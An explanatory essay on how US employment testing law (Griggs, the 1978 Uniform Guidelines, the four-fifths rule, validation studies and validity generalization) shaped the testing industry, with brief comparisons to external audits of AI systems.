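# How the US employment testing industry adapted to validation rules, and what AI audits can learn from it

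## What did US law require employers to prove about their hiring tests?

Employment tests are standardized exercises, scored by a fixed rule, that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. Some sample the work itself, such as having an applicant for a typing job type a letter. Others measure reasoning, mechanical understanding or personality, and a publisher can sell the same test to a bank and a steel mill. In the United States, a small industry of test publishers, consultants and psychologists supplies these tests. Before the 1960s, no federal law required private employers to show that their tests predicted job performance.

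In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer whose test excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers had to show that the test was related to the job. Employers usually show this with a validation study, which gathers evidence that test scores are related to job performance. Since then, employers, test sellers, federal agencies and judges have mostly disputed what such a study must contain and whether an employer may rely on one that someone else did at a different workplace.

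### Title VII and its clause on tests

Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Act, forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It now applies to employers with fifteen or more employees, and it created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce it. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, bars employers from refusing to hire a person because of race, and from limiting or classifying workers in ways that "tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of race.

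Section 703(h) of Title VII allows an employer to act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test" so long as the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The Senate added the clause in response to a case in Illinois. A hearing examiner for the state's fair-employment commission had ruled against the electronics company Motorola, and the decision suggested that employers could never use standardized tests on which white applicants outscored Black ones. Several senators feared that Title VII would have the same effect nationwide. Senator Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests. Senator Case of New Jersey objected that it would protect any test, good or bad, as long as a professional had designed it, and the Senate voted the amendment down. Two days later Tower offered a reworded version, which passed.

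The new wording did not settle what an employer had to show. If "used to discriminate" referred only to motive, an employer that did not intend to discriminate could use any test. The EEOC took a stricter view, announcing in 1966 that a professionally developed test had to fairly measure the knowledge or skills a particular job required, and that a test did not qualify merely because someone claiming expertise had prepared it. In 1970 it told employers to have data available showing that scores predicted, or correlated significantly with, important parts of the work, and it did not accept a publisher's reputation as a substitute.

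### Griggs v. Duke Power

The courts had to choose between these readings in a case about Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station, a power plant in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any of the other four departments. Since 1955 it had required new hires to have a high school diploma to start in any department except Labor. When it stopped openly restricting Black workers to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to move out of that department.

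On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work anywhere but Labor. From September, workers already at the plant who lacked a diploma could transfer to the better "inside" jobs by passing two tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test of general intelligence and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

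The Supreme Court opinion (on FindLaw) gives two sets of figures on the effect of such requirements, neither from Dan River. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers passed a battery of tests including the Wonderlic and the Bennett, compared with 6% of Black test-takers.

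The court of appeals found no intent to discriminate and let both requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling 8–0, with Justice Brennan not taking part. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer's good intent does not excuse a procedure that holds back minority groups and is unrelated to measuring ability to do the job. Congress had put the burden on the employer to show "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". The Court also accepted the EEOC's reading of the testing clause, giving it "great deference".

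Duke Power could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. One of its vice presidents testified that the company adopted them because it judged that they would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired without diplomas before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions.

The ruling made employers liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral hiring practice screens out one protected group at a markedly higher rate. Employers could now break the law without intending to. The Court wanted better evidence for tests, since Burger called them useful and insisted that less qualified applicants had no claim to preference. Tests had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". That requirement is awkward for a test like the Wonderlic, which is sold as suitable for many jobs. The Court did not specify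 what an adequate study looks like, how strong the link between score and performance must be, or whether a study from another power plant would count. It did not need to, because Duke Power had done no study.

### The order of proof

Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII, in section 703(k), which sets out three steps. If a warehouse company gives a general reading test to applicants for forklift jobs, a rejected applicant must first demonstrate, usually with statistics, that the test causes a disparate impact. An unbalanced workforce is not enough evidence, although a court may treat the whole hiring process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated. The company must then demonstrate that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, the applicant can still win at the third step by showing that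 the company refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparate impact, perhaps a test that uses only the warning labels and loading sheets drivers read on the job.

Under the Act, "demonstrates" means both producing evidence and persuading the court, so the employer loses the second step if the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court had required the employer only to produce evidence of a business justification, leaving workers to persuade the court that the justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of persuasion back to the employer and tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Wards Cove decision. Congress kept the decision's requirement that workers identify the specific practice at fault, as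 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel noted in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

Congress never defined "job related" or "business necessity". The most detailed guidance on what evidence would satisfy a judge came from federal agencies.

### The 1978 Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

In August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (the 1978 Guidelines). The agencies wanted to replace their earlier principles with a single set that applied to the federal government as well as other employers. The Guidelines describe how the agencies would enforce the law, and judges decide how much weight to give them in court. The Supreme Court had already measured an employer's study against an earlier EEOC version in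 *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). The Guidelines remained in place until 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared them unlawful and the government's personnel office, OPM, removed them from its hiring regulations.

The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) covered interviews, application forms, education requirements and physical standards as well as written tests, and applied to unions and many public bodies as well as private firms. They treated a procedure with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it or could otherwise justify it under federal law. If a procedure had no disparate impact, the employer had no duty to validate it, even if it did not predict job performance.

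An employer whose test had a disparate impact could therefore comply either by proving that the test was valid or by changing its procedures until the gap between groups shrank. The Guidelines expressly allowed the second option, provided that the new procedures were lawful and as job-related as possible.

Whether an employer had to justify a test depended mostly on the four-fifths rule. Suppose 200 white and 100 Black people apply to a company, which hires 100 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.60, and since that is below four-fifths, or 0.80, the agencies would generally infer a disparate impact. If the company had hired 40 Black applicants, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which satisfies the rule. The pass rates that the Court cited in Griggs, 6% and 58%, give a ratio of about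 0.10.

The agencies were careful to call this a rule of thumb. In their question-and-answer supplement, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, they worked through cases where it misleads in each direction:

- An employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but the numbers are so small that the agencies would not ask for validity evidence without more information, such as hiring rates over a longer period.
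- An employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which in the agencies' illustration disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, and the rule detects nothing. The agencies would find a disparate impact all the same, because the figures are national and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to lose out.

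The agencies said they did not simply test whether the difference was statistically significant because even a large, real difference will often fail such a test in a small sample, and because they wanted a measure any employer could apply. They did use significance tests where an employer made many selections.

The agencies also looked first at the result of the whole hiring process, the "bottom line". If the process had no disparate impact overall, they usually would not examine its separate parts, even if one test screened out one group heavily. Section 703(k) instead directs the worker and the court to the particular practice.

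### Three kinds of evidence

Once an employer had to validate a test, it could choose among three kinds of evidence. Each looks different for the same job, such as an emergency dispatcher who takes calls and sends out ambulances.

Criterion-related evidence comes from statistically comparing test scores with a criterion, meaning a measure of job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. A city might give its dispatcher applicants a memory test, hire without looking at the scores, and check a year later whether the dispatchers who scored higher also earned better ratings. It could instead test its current dispatchers and use their current ratings, which is faster but leaves out everyone the city turned away or dismissed. The technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) called for safeguards to keep test scores from influencing the ratings, and for attention to bias in the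 ratings. If supervisors unfairly mark down Black dispatchers, a test on which Black applicants score lower will look more accurate than it is.

Content evidence shows that a test resembles the job. The city could seat applicants at a console, play recorded calls and score how accurately they log each address. It would not need performance ratings, but it would need a job analysis, a systematic description of the tasks that make up the work, to show that the exercise represents them fairly. The agencies barred this approach as the main support for any test of a mental trait, including intelligence, aptitude, personality, judgment and leadership. They also barred it for skills that new employees would learn on the job.

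Construct evidence concerns a trait that underlies job performance. The city might argue that good dispatchers can divide their attention between a caller and a screen, and then present data showing that its test measures that ability. Both claims have to be true, and the agencies described this strategy as more complex than the other two.

Under these rules, an employer using a general intelligence test such as the Wonderlic could not use the cheapest method of validation, because such a test is not a sample of the work. The employer needed performance data or an elaborate argument about traits. Under certain conditions, the Guidelines also allowed employers to rely on validation studies conducted by other employers or test publishers, including those in a publisher's manual.

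### What a coefficient of .25 buys

A criterion-related study produces a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and the measure of job performance. It ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means the scores don't help predict who will do well and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. A coefficient of .25 can sound tiny or large, depending on who describes it.

A test with a coefficient of .25 looks weak. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with the scores, which is about 6%. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above the average will, on average, perform a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread; about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average.)

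A test with a coefficient of .25 can still be useful to an employer. Suppose that 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and that half of the applicants would be good workers. A company that chose by lottery would hire about 10 good workers. If it hired the 20 highest scorers on the test, it would get about 13, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A perfect test would give it 20. For a company that hires thousands of people a year, three more good workers in every 20 hires is worth paying for. But the test would still be wrong about many of the people it rejected. About 37 of those 80 would have been good workers, compared with about 40 under a lottery.

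The agencies set no minimum coefficient. They generally asked that the relationship be statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than one time in twenty. Whether a coefficient reaches that level depends on the size of the study. By the conventional two-sided test, an observed coefficient must be about .36 with 30 workers, .25 with 62, and .05 with 1,600. The agencies warned, however, that they would look closely at any employer who relied on a low coefficient from a large study when the disparate impact was also large. An employer with only a few dozen people in a job might be unable to prove that a useful test worked. The Guidelines allowed such an employer to pool jobs with substantially the same major duties. They also did not require a study where one was technically infeasible, but the employer then still had to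 reduce the disparate impact or justify the test in some other way.

An employer that ran a validity study was also supposed to look for other procedures that were about equally valid and had less disparate impact, a search that the statute's third step leaves to the worker who sues. Where numbers allowed, the employer was also to investigate whether the test was fair. Under the agencies' definition, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower on it without doing correspondingly worse on the job. The agencies called fairness "a developing concept", and they expected fairness studies mainly from large employers and test developers, because such a study needs a good number of workers from each group.

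### Who supplied the proof

Few employers could do this work themselves. Test vendors published and sold the tests, and professional standards required them to offer evidence of validity. Consultants analyzed jobs, ran studies and wrote the reports an employer would need in an investigation. Many people in both trades were industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists, who build and validate employment tests. The agencies intended the Guidelines to be consistent with the psychologists' published standards. The employer bought the test, paid for the study and carried the legal risk. Title VII's prohibitions apply to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs, and do not name test publishers. The EEOC and the Departments of Labor and Justice enforced the rules within their own jurisdictions, and judges, few of them trained in statistics, decided whether a contested study was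 good enough.

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system or its developer against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. One type, the bias audit, compares a hiring tool's selection rates or scores across groups, much like the four-fifths calculation. Other audits look for dangerous abilities in general-purpose models, or check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. Employment testing is a useful comparison because in both cases a regulated party must produce technical evidence that few outsiders can check. American employers have had to do this since 1971. The regulated party holds the data and often pays the experts who analyze it. A laborer at Dan River could see that he needed to pass the Wonderlic to get a better job, but not whether its scores had anything to do with running a power plant. The company had the personnel records and had never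 checked. Regulators and the public are in a similar position when an AI developer reports that its system is safe or fair.

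## How did employers, test vendors and consultants respond to the mandate?

Many employers gave up their tests, which spared them the expense of defending the scores. In a 1983 survey, the few firms that gave figures had spent between $1,000 and $100,000 on developing and validating tests. Other employers kept testing but looked for cheaper evidence of validity, shared the cost of a validation study, or switched to tests on which racial groups scored more alike. Some made sure that their overall hiring looked balanced so that no agency would ask about the test.

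### Dropping the tests

Venne (1987) compiled the main surveys of the period in *Psychological Testing in Personnel Selection*, a research essay at Queen's University in Canada. The most useful came from the American Society for Personnel Administration and the Bureau of National Affairs, a publisher. O'Keefe and Vedder (2008) give earlier figures in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. SIOP, the professional society of industrial-organizational psychologists, gives a later one on its page *How Many U.S. Companies Use Employment Tests?*

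| Year | Employers who reported using tests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 64% | O'Keefe and Vedder |
| 1963 | 84% in one survey, about 90% in another | O'Keefe and Vedder; Venne |
| 1971 | 55% | Venne |
| 1975 | About 60% of larger firms, 39% of smaller ones | Venne |
| 1983 | 75% used skill tests or work samples, 20% mental ability tests, 9% personality tests | Venne |
| 2001 | 20% used cognitive ability tests, 13% personality tests | SIOP |

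These figures show a decline after 1963 but not its exact size, because the surveyors asked different firms different questions. The 75% for 1983 covers only skill tests and work samples, such as typing tests. Venne could not tell whether testing as a whole had risen or fallen since 1971.

Griggs probably did not cause much of the drop between 1963 and 1971, since the Court decided the case only in March 1971. Title VII and the EEOC's first guidance came earlier. Some employers told the 1971 surveyors that they were dropping tests because validation was too expensive, too slow or not feasible. In the 1975 survey, most firms reported cutting back over the previous five years, a period that includes the years just after Griggs.

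Canadian provinces also prohibited discriminatory tests and required proof of validity, but by 1981 testing had not fallen as much there as in the United States. This suggests that American lawsuits and enforcement mattered more than the principle that tests must be job-related, though the comparison is rough because fewer Canadian firms had tested in the first place.

Employers who dropped tests relied on interviews, references and school records to choose among applicants. In an early case described by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in 1968, a personnel manager, under the pseudonym Albert Charles, noticed that minority workers were doing better on the job than on his tests. He dropped all but one test for applicants he considered "culturally disadvantaged" and made the interview decisive. Years later the trade magazine Workforce still found companies that used no written tests and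 relied on interviews and recommendations.

Employers who replaced a decent test with an informal interview probably became worse at predicting who would do well. Venne cites a 1984 analysis by the psychologists John and Ronda Hunter, which put the average validity coefficient at .53 for cognitive ability tests, .26 for reference checks and .14 for interviews. Other psychologists dispute the statistical corrections included in the .53, and later research found much higher validity for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

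Interviews were also harder to challenge in court. The 1978 Guidelines covered them, but if an interviewer recorded no score, a rejected applicant had little to analyze. According to *Employee Selection and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act*, a legal review, the Supreme Court did not settle until 1988, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, that disparate impact claims could cover subjective judgments. Even before then, employers could not assume that subjective hiring was safe. *The Georgia Power Case* (Gleisner, 1974), a law review comment sympathetic to employers, cites a 1973 decision in which the EEOC found a company's "highly subjective hiring system" unlawful and told it to adopt an objective one.

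O'Keefe and Vedder hypothesize that employers also turned to college degrees. They argue that a company that could no longer test applicants for general ability could rely on colleges to sort them, which would have raised both enrollment and the pay advantage of graduates. But Griggs struck down a diploma requirement together with the tests, so a degree requirement was in principle just as open to legal challenge. Enrollment also rose for reasons unrelated to testing law. O'Keefe and Vedder say their hypothesis needs more research, and that seems right.

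Testing recovered in the 1980s. *Employment Testing* (Madigan, Scott and colleagues, 1986) credited part of the revival to the federal US Employment Service, whose local offices tested job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) and referred high scorers to employers. Michigan's offices tested 73,600 applicants in 1985. The Service told employers they did not need to validate the GATB themselves. It relied on validity generalization, a statistical argument based on studies at other workplaces.

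### Showing that the test resembles the job

Employers who kept testing could avoid the expense of a statistical study by using content evidence, which also suited jobs with few workers. Content evidence still took a lot of paperwork, which many employers paid consultants to produce.

A consultant would typically start by listing the tasks that make up the job, drawing on interviews and observation. Workers and supervisors then rated how often they did each task and how much it mattered. The consultant listed the knowledge and skills that the important tasks required, and a panel matched each test question to that list. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a way of putting a number on the panel's judgment. Each panelist marks a question as essential to the job or not, and the question's content validity ratio (CVR) is

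CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2),

where N is the number of panelists and n is the number who marked it essential. If nine of ten panelists call a question essential, the ratio is (9 − 5) ÷ 5, or .80. If five do, it is 0, and if none do, it is −1.

The ratio has the same range as a validity coefficient, but it measures only how much the panelists agree. A question can have a ratio of .80 even if applicants who answer it correctly do no better at the job. The panelists are also usually the employer's own staff. These limits hardly matter for a typing test, which is very close to the work itself, but they matter more for a written firefighter exam, because most of a firefighter's work isn't written.

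The 1983 survey fits this incentive. Firms were almost four times as likely to use skill tests or work samples as mental ability tests, for which the Guidelines did not accept content evidence. But employers would have given many of these skill tests and work samples anyway. Firms tested office and clerical applicants more than any other group in both 1971 and 1983, and typing tests were in use before Title VII.

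Consultants made a business of helping employers comply. More than a third of firms in the 1983 survey had used an outside consultant to validate their procedures. Venne also reports that only 16% had validated any procedure under the federal guidelines, so the first figure is probably a share of that 16%. The business has lasted. One online copy of the EEOC's questions and answers on the Guidelines carries advertisements from Biddle Consulting Group for test validation, job analysis software, affirmative action software and ready-made tests for firefighters, police officers and 911 dispatchers.

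Vendors also sold narrower tests. O'Keefe and Vedder describe Brainbench, a Virginia company that offered more than 600 tests, mostly of computer and technical skills and usually covering one topic or program each. They found few legal challenges to such tests. It is hard to argue that an Excel test is unrelated to a job that consists mainly of working in Excel.

### Sharing the cost of a study

An employer who wanted to show that test scores predicted job performance needed enough workers to study. At a power plant with 20 operators, an observed validity coefficient has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant, which is higher than most tests achieve. If ten plants pool their data, each with 20 operators doing the same job, a coefficient of .14 is enough.

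The agencies encouraged cooperative studies. Under the 1978 Guidelines (eCFR text), an employer who took part in an adequate cooperative study did not need evidence specific to its own site, unless something about its situation was likely to affect validity significantly. Trade associations were well placed to organize these studies because their members had the same jobs to fill. The Edison Electric Institute, the association of electric utilities, sponsored an industry-wide study of tests for power plant operators, which the psychologist Marvin Dunnette and colleagues reported in 1982. Duke Power had lacked this kind of evidence. Life insurers had a similar arrangement. The contributors to *Test Policy and the Politics of Opportunity Allocation* (Gifford, 1989) include an executive in charge of "Agent Selection Services" at an insurance industry research association.

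Educational Testing Service, a large nonprofit test developer, also worked with the US Civil Service Commission on a six-year study of whether tests predicted job performance without racial bias. According to ATD's *Study Explodes Employment Test 'Myths'*, a report in a journal for trainers, the researchers concluded that scores could be related to performance if employers chose and used the tests properly.

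Pooling probably produced better evidence than most employers could have produced alone. Its weakness is that it assumes the jobs are alike. A pooled coefficient is an average, so it may not reveal a plant where the test works badly. The studies' organizers also had an interest in the result, since publishers wanted to sell their tests and associations wanted to give their members something they could use.

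### Choosing tests with smaller gaps

The Guidelines required validation only when a test had a disparate impact, so an employer could avoid a validation study by choosing a test on which groups scored similarly.

Madigan and colleagues report figures for the GATB that show how much the choice of test matters. If an employer set the passing score at the white average, about half of white applicants would pass. Among Black applicants, 23% would pass on cognitive ability and 41% on psychomotor ability, which covers coordination and dexterity. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate would be 0.46 on cognitive ability and 0.82 on psychomotor ability. An employer using only the psychomotor score would just satisfy the four-fifths rule, even if dexterity mattered little in the job.

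Personality tests had even smaller gaps, but psychologists long thought little of them as hiring tools. Guion and Gottier (1965), in *Validity of Personality Measures in Personnel Selection*, reviewed a dozen years of research and found no general basis for recommending them. Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, revived interest by showing that conscientiousness predicted performance in every occupational group they examined, though the corrected correlation was only a little above .20.

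The surveys suggest a modest shift to personality tests, from 9% of firms in 1983 to 13% in 2001, though the two surveys covered different populations. Some large employers do rely on the tests heavily. Upturn's *Essential Work*, a study of how big companies hire, found them in use "at scale", with some questions that had no apparent connection to the job. Vendors worked on that problem. Judy Chartrand of Pearson, whose Harcourt business was a leading test publisher, told O'Keefe and Vedder that many publishers were writing personality questions set in a workplace, and that the tests "still measure the same underlying concepts". Setting a question in a workplace makes it look more job-related, but does not by itself make it a better predictor.

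Integrity tests ask applicants about their past conduct or their attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, and racial groups score about the same on them. Some employers had used lie detectors for the same purpose. In an American Management Association survey, *Workplace Testing Results New AMA Survey*, 4.7% of respondents gave polygraph tests to new hires. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants, which left written tests as the obvious substitute.

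Much of the evidence for integrity tests came from the companies selling them. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and found a corrected correlation of .15 with job performance. The correlation was .27 in studies by the tests' publishers and .12 in studies by others. Publishers may have had better data or been less likely to release disappointing results. An employer who relied on the publishers' figure would have expected a correlation about twice as high as outside researchers found.

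### Balancing the totals

An employer could also keep an unvalidated test and offset its effects later in the process, since the agencies were usually satisfied if the final selections (the "bottom line") were balanced. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Linda Gottfredson argued that employers who risked lawsuits over either imbalance or racial preferences generally chose preferences. This is her judgment rather than a survey result, but fear of lawsuits was a real motive. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), one argument for Kaiser Aluminum's plan to bring more Black workers into its training program was that the company feared lawsuits without it. The Supreme Court upheld the plan on other grounds.

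The Supreme Court considered the bottom line in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency gave a written test to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors. The pass rate was 80% for white candidates (206 of 259) and 54% for Black candidates (26 of 48), a ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had been working as provisional supervisors failed the test and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates who had passed. That was 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, so by the bottom line the process favored Black candidates.

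The Court ruled 5–4 that this was no defense. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting some Black employees does not compensate others whom an unjustified test has excluded. The state would have to show that the test was job-related.

Teal made it riskier to use a test as a pass-fail barrier, but Justice Powell pointed out in dissent that an employer could avoid the problem by combining the score with other factors in a single overall decision. Applicants would then have no separate barrier to challenge, and the overall results would be balanced. He also warned that public employers with little money might resort to simple quotas. The agencies could still decide not to investigate an employer whose totals looked balanced. The Employment Service went further and adjusted the scores themselves by ranking applicants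 within their own racial group.

### Who carried the legal risk

In all these arrangements the employer was the one likely to be sued. Under the 1978 Guidelines, publishers had a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, but "users are cautioned that they are responsible for compliance with these guidelines". The agencies advised employers to make sure, before buying a test, that the publisher had the necessary evidence and would make it available. They would not accept promotional literature, figures on how many companies used the test, or testimonials from sellers and consultants as a substitute.

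In *United States v. Georgia Power Co.* (1973), the court of appeals ruled against the company even though it had paid an industrial psychologist to validate its tests. Gleisner noted that the EEOC had no list of approved tests, so most employers would have to validate even standard commercial tests themselves.

Vendors could therefore sell more than the test, because employers also wanted technical manuals, a local study if they could afford one, and an expert witness to defend the results. A vendor whose evidence failed in court might lose customers, but the employer owed the back pay. Publishers could also leave buyers to match the test to the job. Harcourt still sold the Bennett test that Duke Power had used. Chartrand defended it for jobs such as toolmaking, but said that "employers need to use assessments that are directly mapped to job competencies."

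Employers had only a weak reason to go beyond what a lawsuit might require. In 1983 only a very small percentage of firms reported any legal challenge to their selection procedures. A validation report served as insurance against lawsuits, and once an employer had one, it had little reason to keep checking the test. At the EEOC's *Meeting of May 16, 2007* (2007), a lawyer who had sued large companies over their apprenticeship tests said that companies would create a solid validation study and then neglect it.

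### Did hiring get better?

Defenders of the mandate can point to the tests it drove out. Patrick Patterson, a civil rights lawyer, recounts in Gifford's volume that the EEOC's early investigators kept finding tests that excluded minority applicants without serving any business need. Some companies, including Duke Power, had introduced tests just as they lost the legal right to exclude Black workers openly. The mandate also improved research. Even Gottfredson, a critic of disparate impact law, wrote that Griggs, which "virtually paralyzed" testing in the short term, pushed psychologists to pay more attention to bias and validity.

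A 1971 comment in the Harvard Law Review, which Gleisner quotes, predicted that the EEOC's rules would force companies to abandon valid tests because proving their validity would cost too much. In 1975 Justice Blackmun warned that too rigid a reading of the rules would leave employers to choose between "an impossibly expensive and complex validation study" and subjective quotas.

The surveys give the critics some support. In 1971, 53% of firms said they had validated their tests, but in 1983 only 16% said they had validated any selection procedure under the federal guidelines. The later question was stricter, which probably explains part of the fall, but 16% would still be surprisingly low if the mandate had led most employers to check their methods more carefully.

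The surveys cannot show whether the tests that employers dropped were any good, because many of those employers had never checked them against their own workers' performance.

The best evidence on how interviews compared with tests comes from a national retailer that switched from informal screening to a computerized personality test. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied the change, which took about a year across 1,363 stores. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but the stores hired no fewer of them than before, and median job tenure rose by more than 10%. Informal screening had apparently been no more favorable to minority applicants than the test. The retailer was filling hourly jobs, and its test had a smaller racial gap than a test of general intelligence, so we can't infer from this result what happened at a power plant that dropped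 the Wonderlic.

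## How did validity generalization replace studies at the employer's own site?

Until the mid-1970s, most personnel psychologists believed that a test could predict performance well at one company and fail to predict it at another, even for the same job. They called this situational specificity. It implied that an employer could find out whether a test worked only by running a local study, meaning a validation study of its own jobs and workers. Validity generalization is the statistical argument that this belief was wrong, and that many past studies taken together can show that a test is valid for a job without a new study.

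The older belief had evidence behind it. Madigan and colleagues describe thousands of validation studies, run over about 50 years, in which similar tests for similar or identical jobs often produced very different validity coefficients. DeSimone and Fezzey (2023), in *Is it also time to revisit situational specificity?*, quote a 1963 book on industrial testing, which explained that jobs that look the same in two places "often differ in subtle yet important ways." In 1966 the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli argued that a test was very likely to have greater validity in one organization than in another. He knew that chance caused some of the variation, but attributed much of it to real differences between jobs with the same name.

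Nobody identified those differences. In *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) objected that the theory relied on unknown and unobservable features of the workplace and never specified them.

### Why local studies so often failed

Suppose a test has a true correlation of .25 with performance at each of 100 identical power plants. Each plant tests 30 operators and compares their scores with supervisors' ratings. Because the samples are small, the plants will get different results. About two-thirds will observe a correlation between .08 and .42, and a few will observe a negative one.

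Only about 26 of the 100 plants will find a correlation of at least .36, which a study of 30 workers needs for statistical significance. The other 74 will have a useful test but no significant evidence that it works, and anyone comparing the reports would think that the test works at some plants and not at others. The 26 significant studies will also overstate how well the test works, because their correlations will all be at least .36 when the true correlation is .25.

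A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real relationship. For a true correlation of .25, power is about 26% with 30 workers and 50% with 62. It takes about 120 workers to reach 80%, and few employers had that many people in one job. An employer could improve its odds of a significant result by trying several tests and reporting the one that reached significance, but the 1978 Guidelines warned against this because it exaggerates validity.

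In 1976 the psychologists Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Vern Urry published a paper on the power of validation studies. They suggested that "our excessive faith in small-sample studies" might account for much or all of the apparent differences between workplaces. They probably overstated the number of workers many employers needed for a study. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction*, a later note, found that employers usually need substantially fewer workers if they hired them on something other than the test itself. But a study of 30 workers was still a poor way to detect a correlation of .25.

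The Employment Service's records on the GATB, its test for job seekers, show how sample size affects the spread of validity results. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the test in 1989. *GATB Validities*, a chapter of that review, reports that the correlations between the GATB's cognitive score and performance in 755 studies ran from below -.20 to above .70. About half of them fell between .11 and .30, but among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, about 85% did. If most of the variation had come from real differences between workplaces, larger samples would not have reduced it so much.

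### The Schmidt-Hunter method

Schmidt, then at the federal government's personnel office, and Hunter, of Michigan State University, published their method in 1977. They treated the variation in past results as a mixture of real differences and statistical noise, and estimated how much was noise.

The first step is to collect every study of a type of test and average the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies. The second is to calculate how much the results would vary by chance if the true correlation were the same everywhere. If r is the average correlation and N is the average number of workers per study, this expected variance is approximately

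sampling variance = (1 − r²)² ÷ (N − 1).

Subtracting the variance expected by chance from the variance of the observed correlations leaves the part that chance cannot explain. Early versions of the method estimated the chance variance from each study's own correlation. Schmidt and colleagues later switched to the average correlation across studies because the old practice underestimated the chance variance and so made workplaces look more different than they were.

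The next two steps raise the average. Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance, and two supervisors who rate the same workers will partly disagree. A test cannot predict the part of a rating that depends on who gave it, so even an excellent test will have a modest correlation with the ratings. To estimate the correlation with true performance, the researcher divides by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people:

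corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability).

The other correction is for range restriction, the narrowing of scores among people already hired. If a utility hires only people who scored well, its workers will have similar scores, and a study of them cannot show how the rejected low scorers would have done. The correction depends on U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among workers:

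corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1)r²).

Finally, the researcher looks at the remaining spread. If the spread is small and nearly all of the estimated correlations are above zero, the test should have some validity in a workplace that nobody has studied. Researchers usually report a 90% credibility value, the level that 90% of the true correlations should exceed. It is the average correlation minus 1.28 times the remaining standard deviation.

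### A worked example from the GATB

Hunter applied the method to 515 GATB studies with 38,620 workers, about 75 per study. The average correlation between the cognitive score and performance was .25, with a standard deviation of .15.

The variance expected from chance is (1 − .25²)² ÷ 74, or .012. The observed variance is .15², or .0225. Chance therefore accounts for about 53% of the observed variance, leaving about .0106, or a standard deviation of .10. Before any other correction, the 90% credibility value is .25 − (1.28 × .10), or about .12.

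Hunter assumed a reliability of .60 for measures of job performance, so the first correction gives .25 ÷ √.60, or .32. For range restriction, Hunter estimated that the standard deviation among workers was .67 of the standard deviation among applicants, so U is 1 ÷ .67, or 1.49. The second correction gives

(.32 × 1.49) ÷ √(1 + 1.23 × .32²) = .45.

Applying the same corrections to the credibility value of .12 raises it to about .22. On these assumptions, the test's true correlation would be above .22 in about nine out of ten jobs.

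Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, confirm both of Hunter's inputs and the result of .45 for job performance. The National Academies' committee instead gave Hunter's range ratio as .80, which would raise a validity of .25 only to .39. The accounts appear to differ because they used different estimates of how widely scores vary in the whole workforce, about 61 points in Hunter's work and 53 in the committee's.

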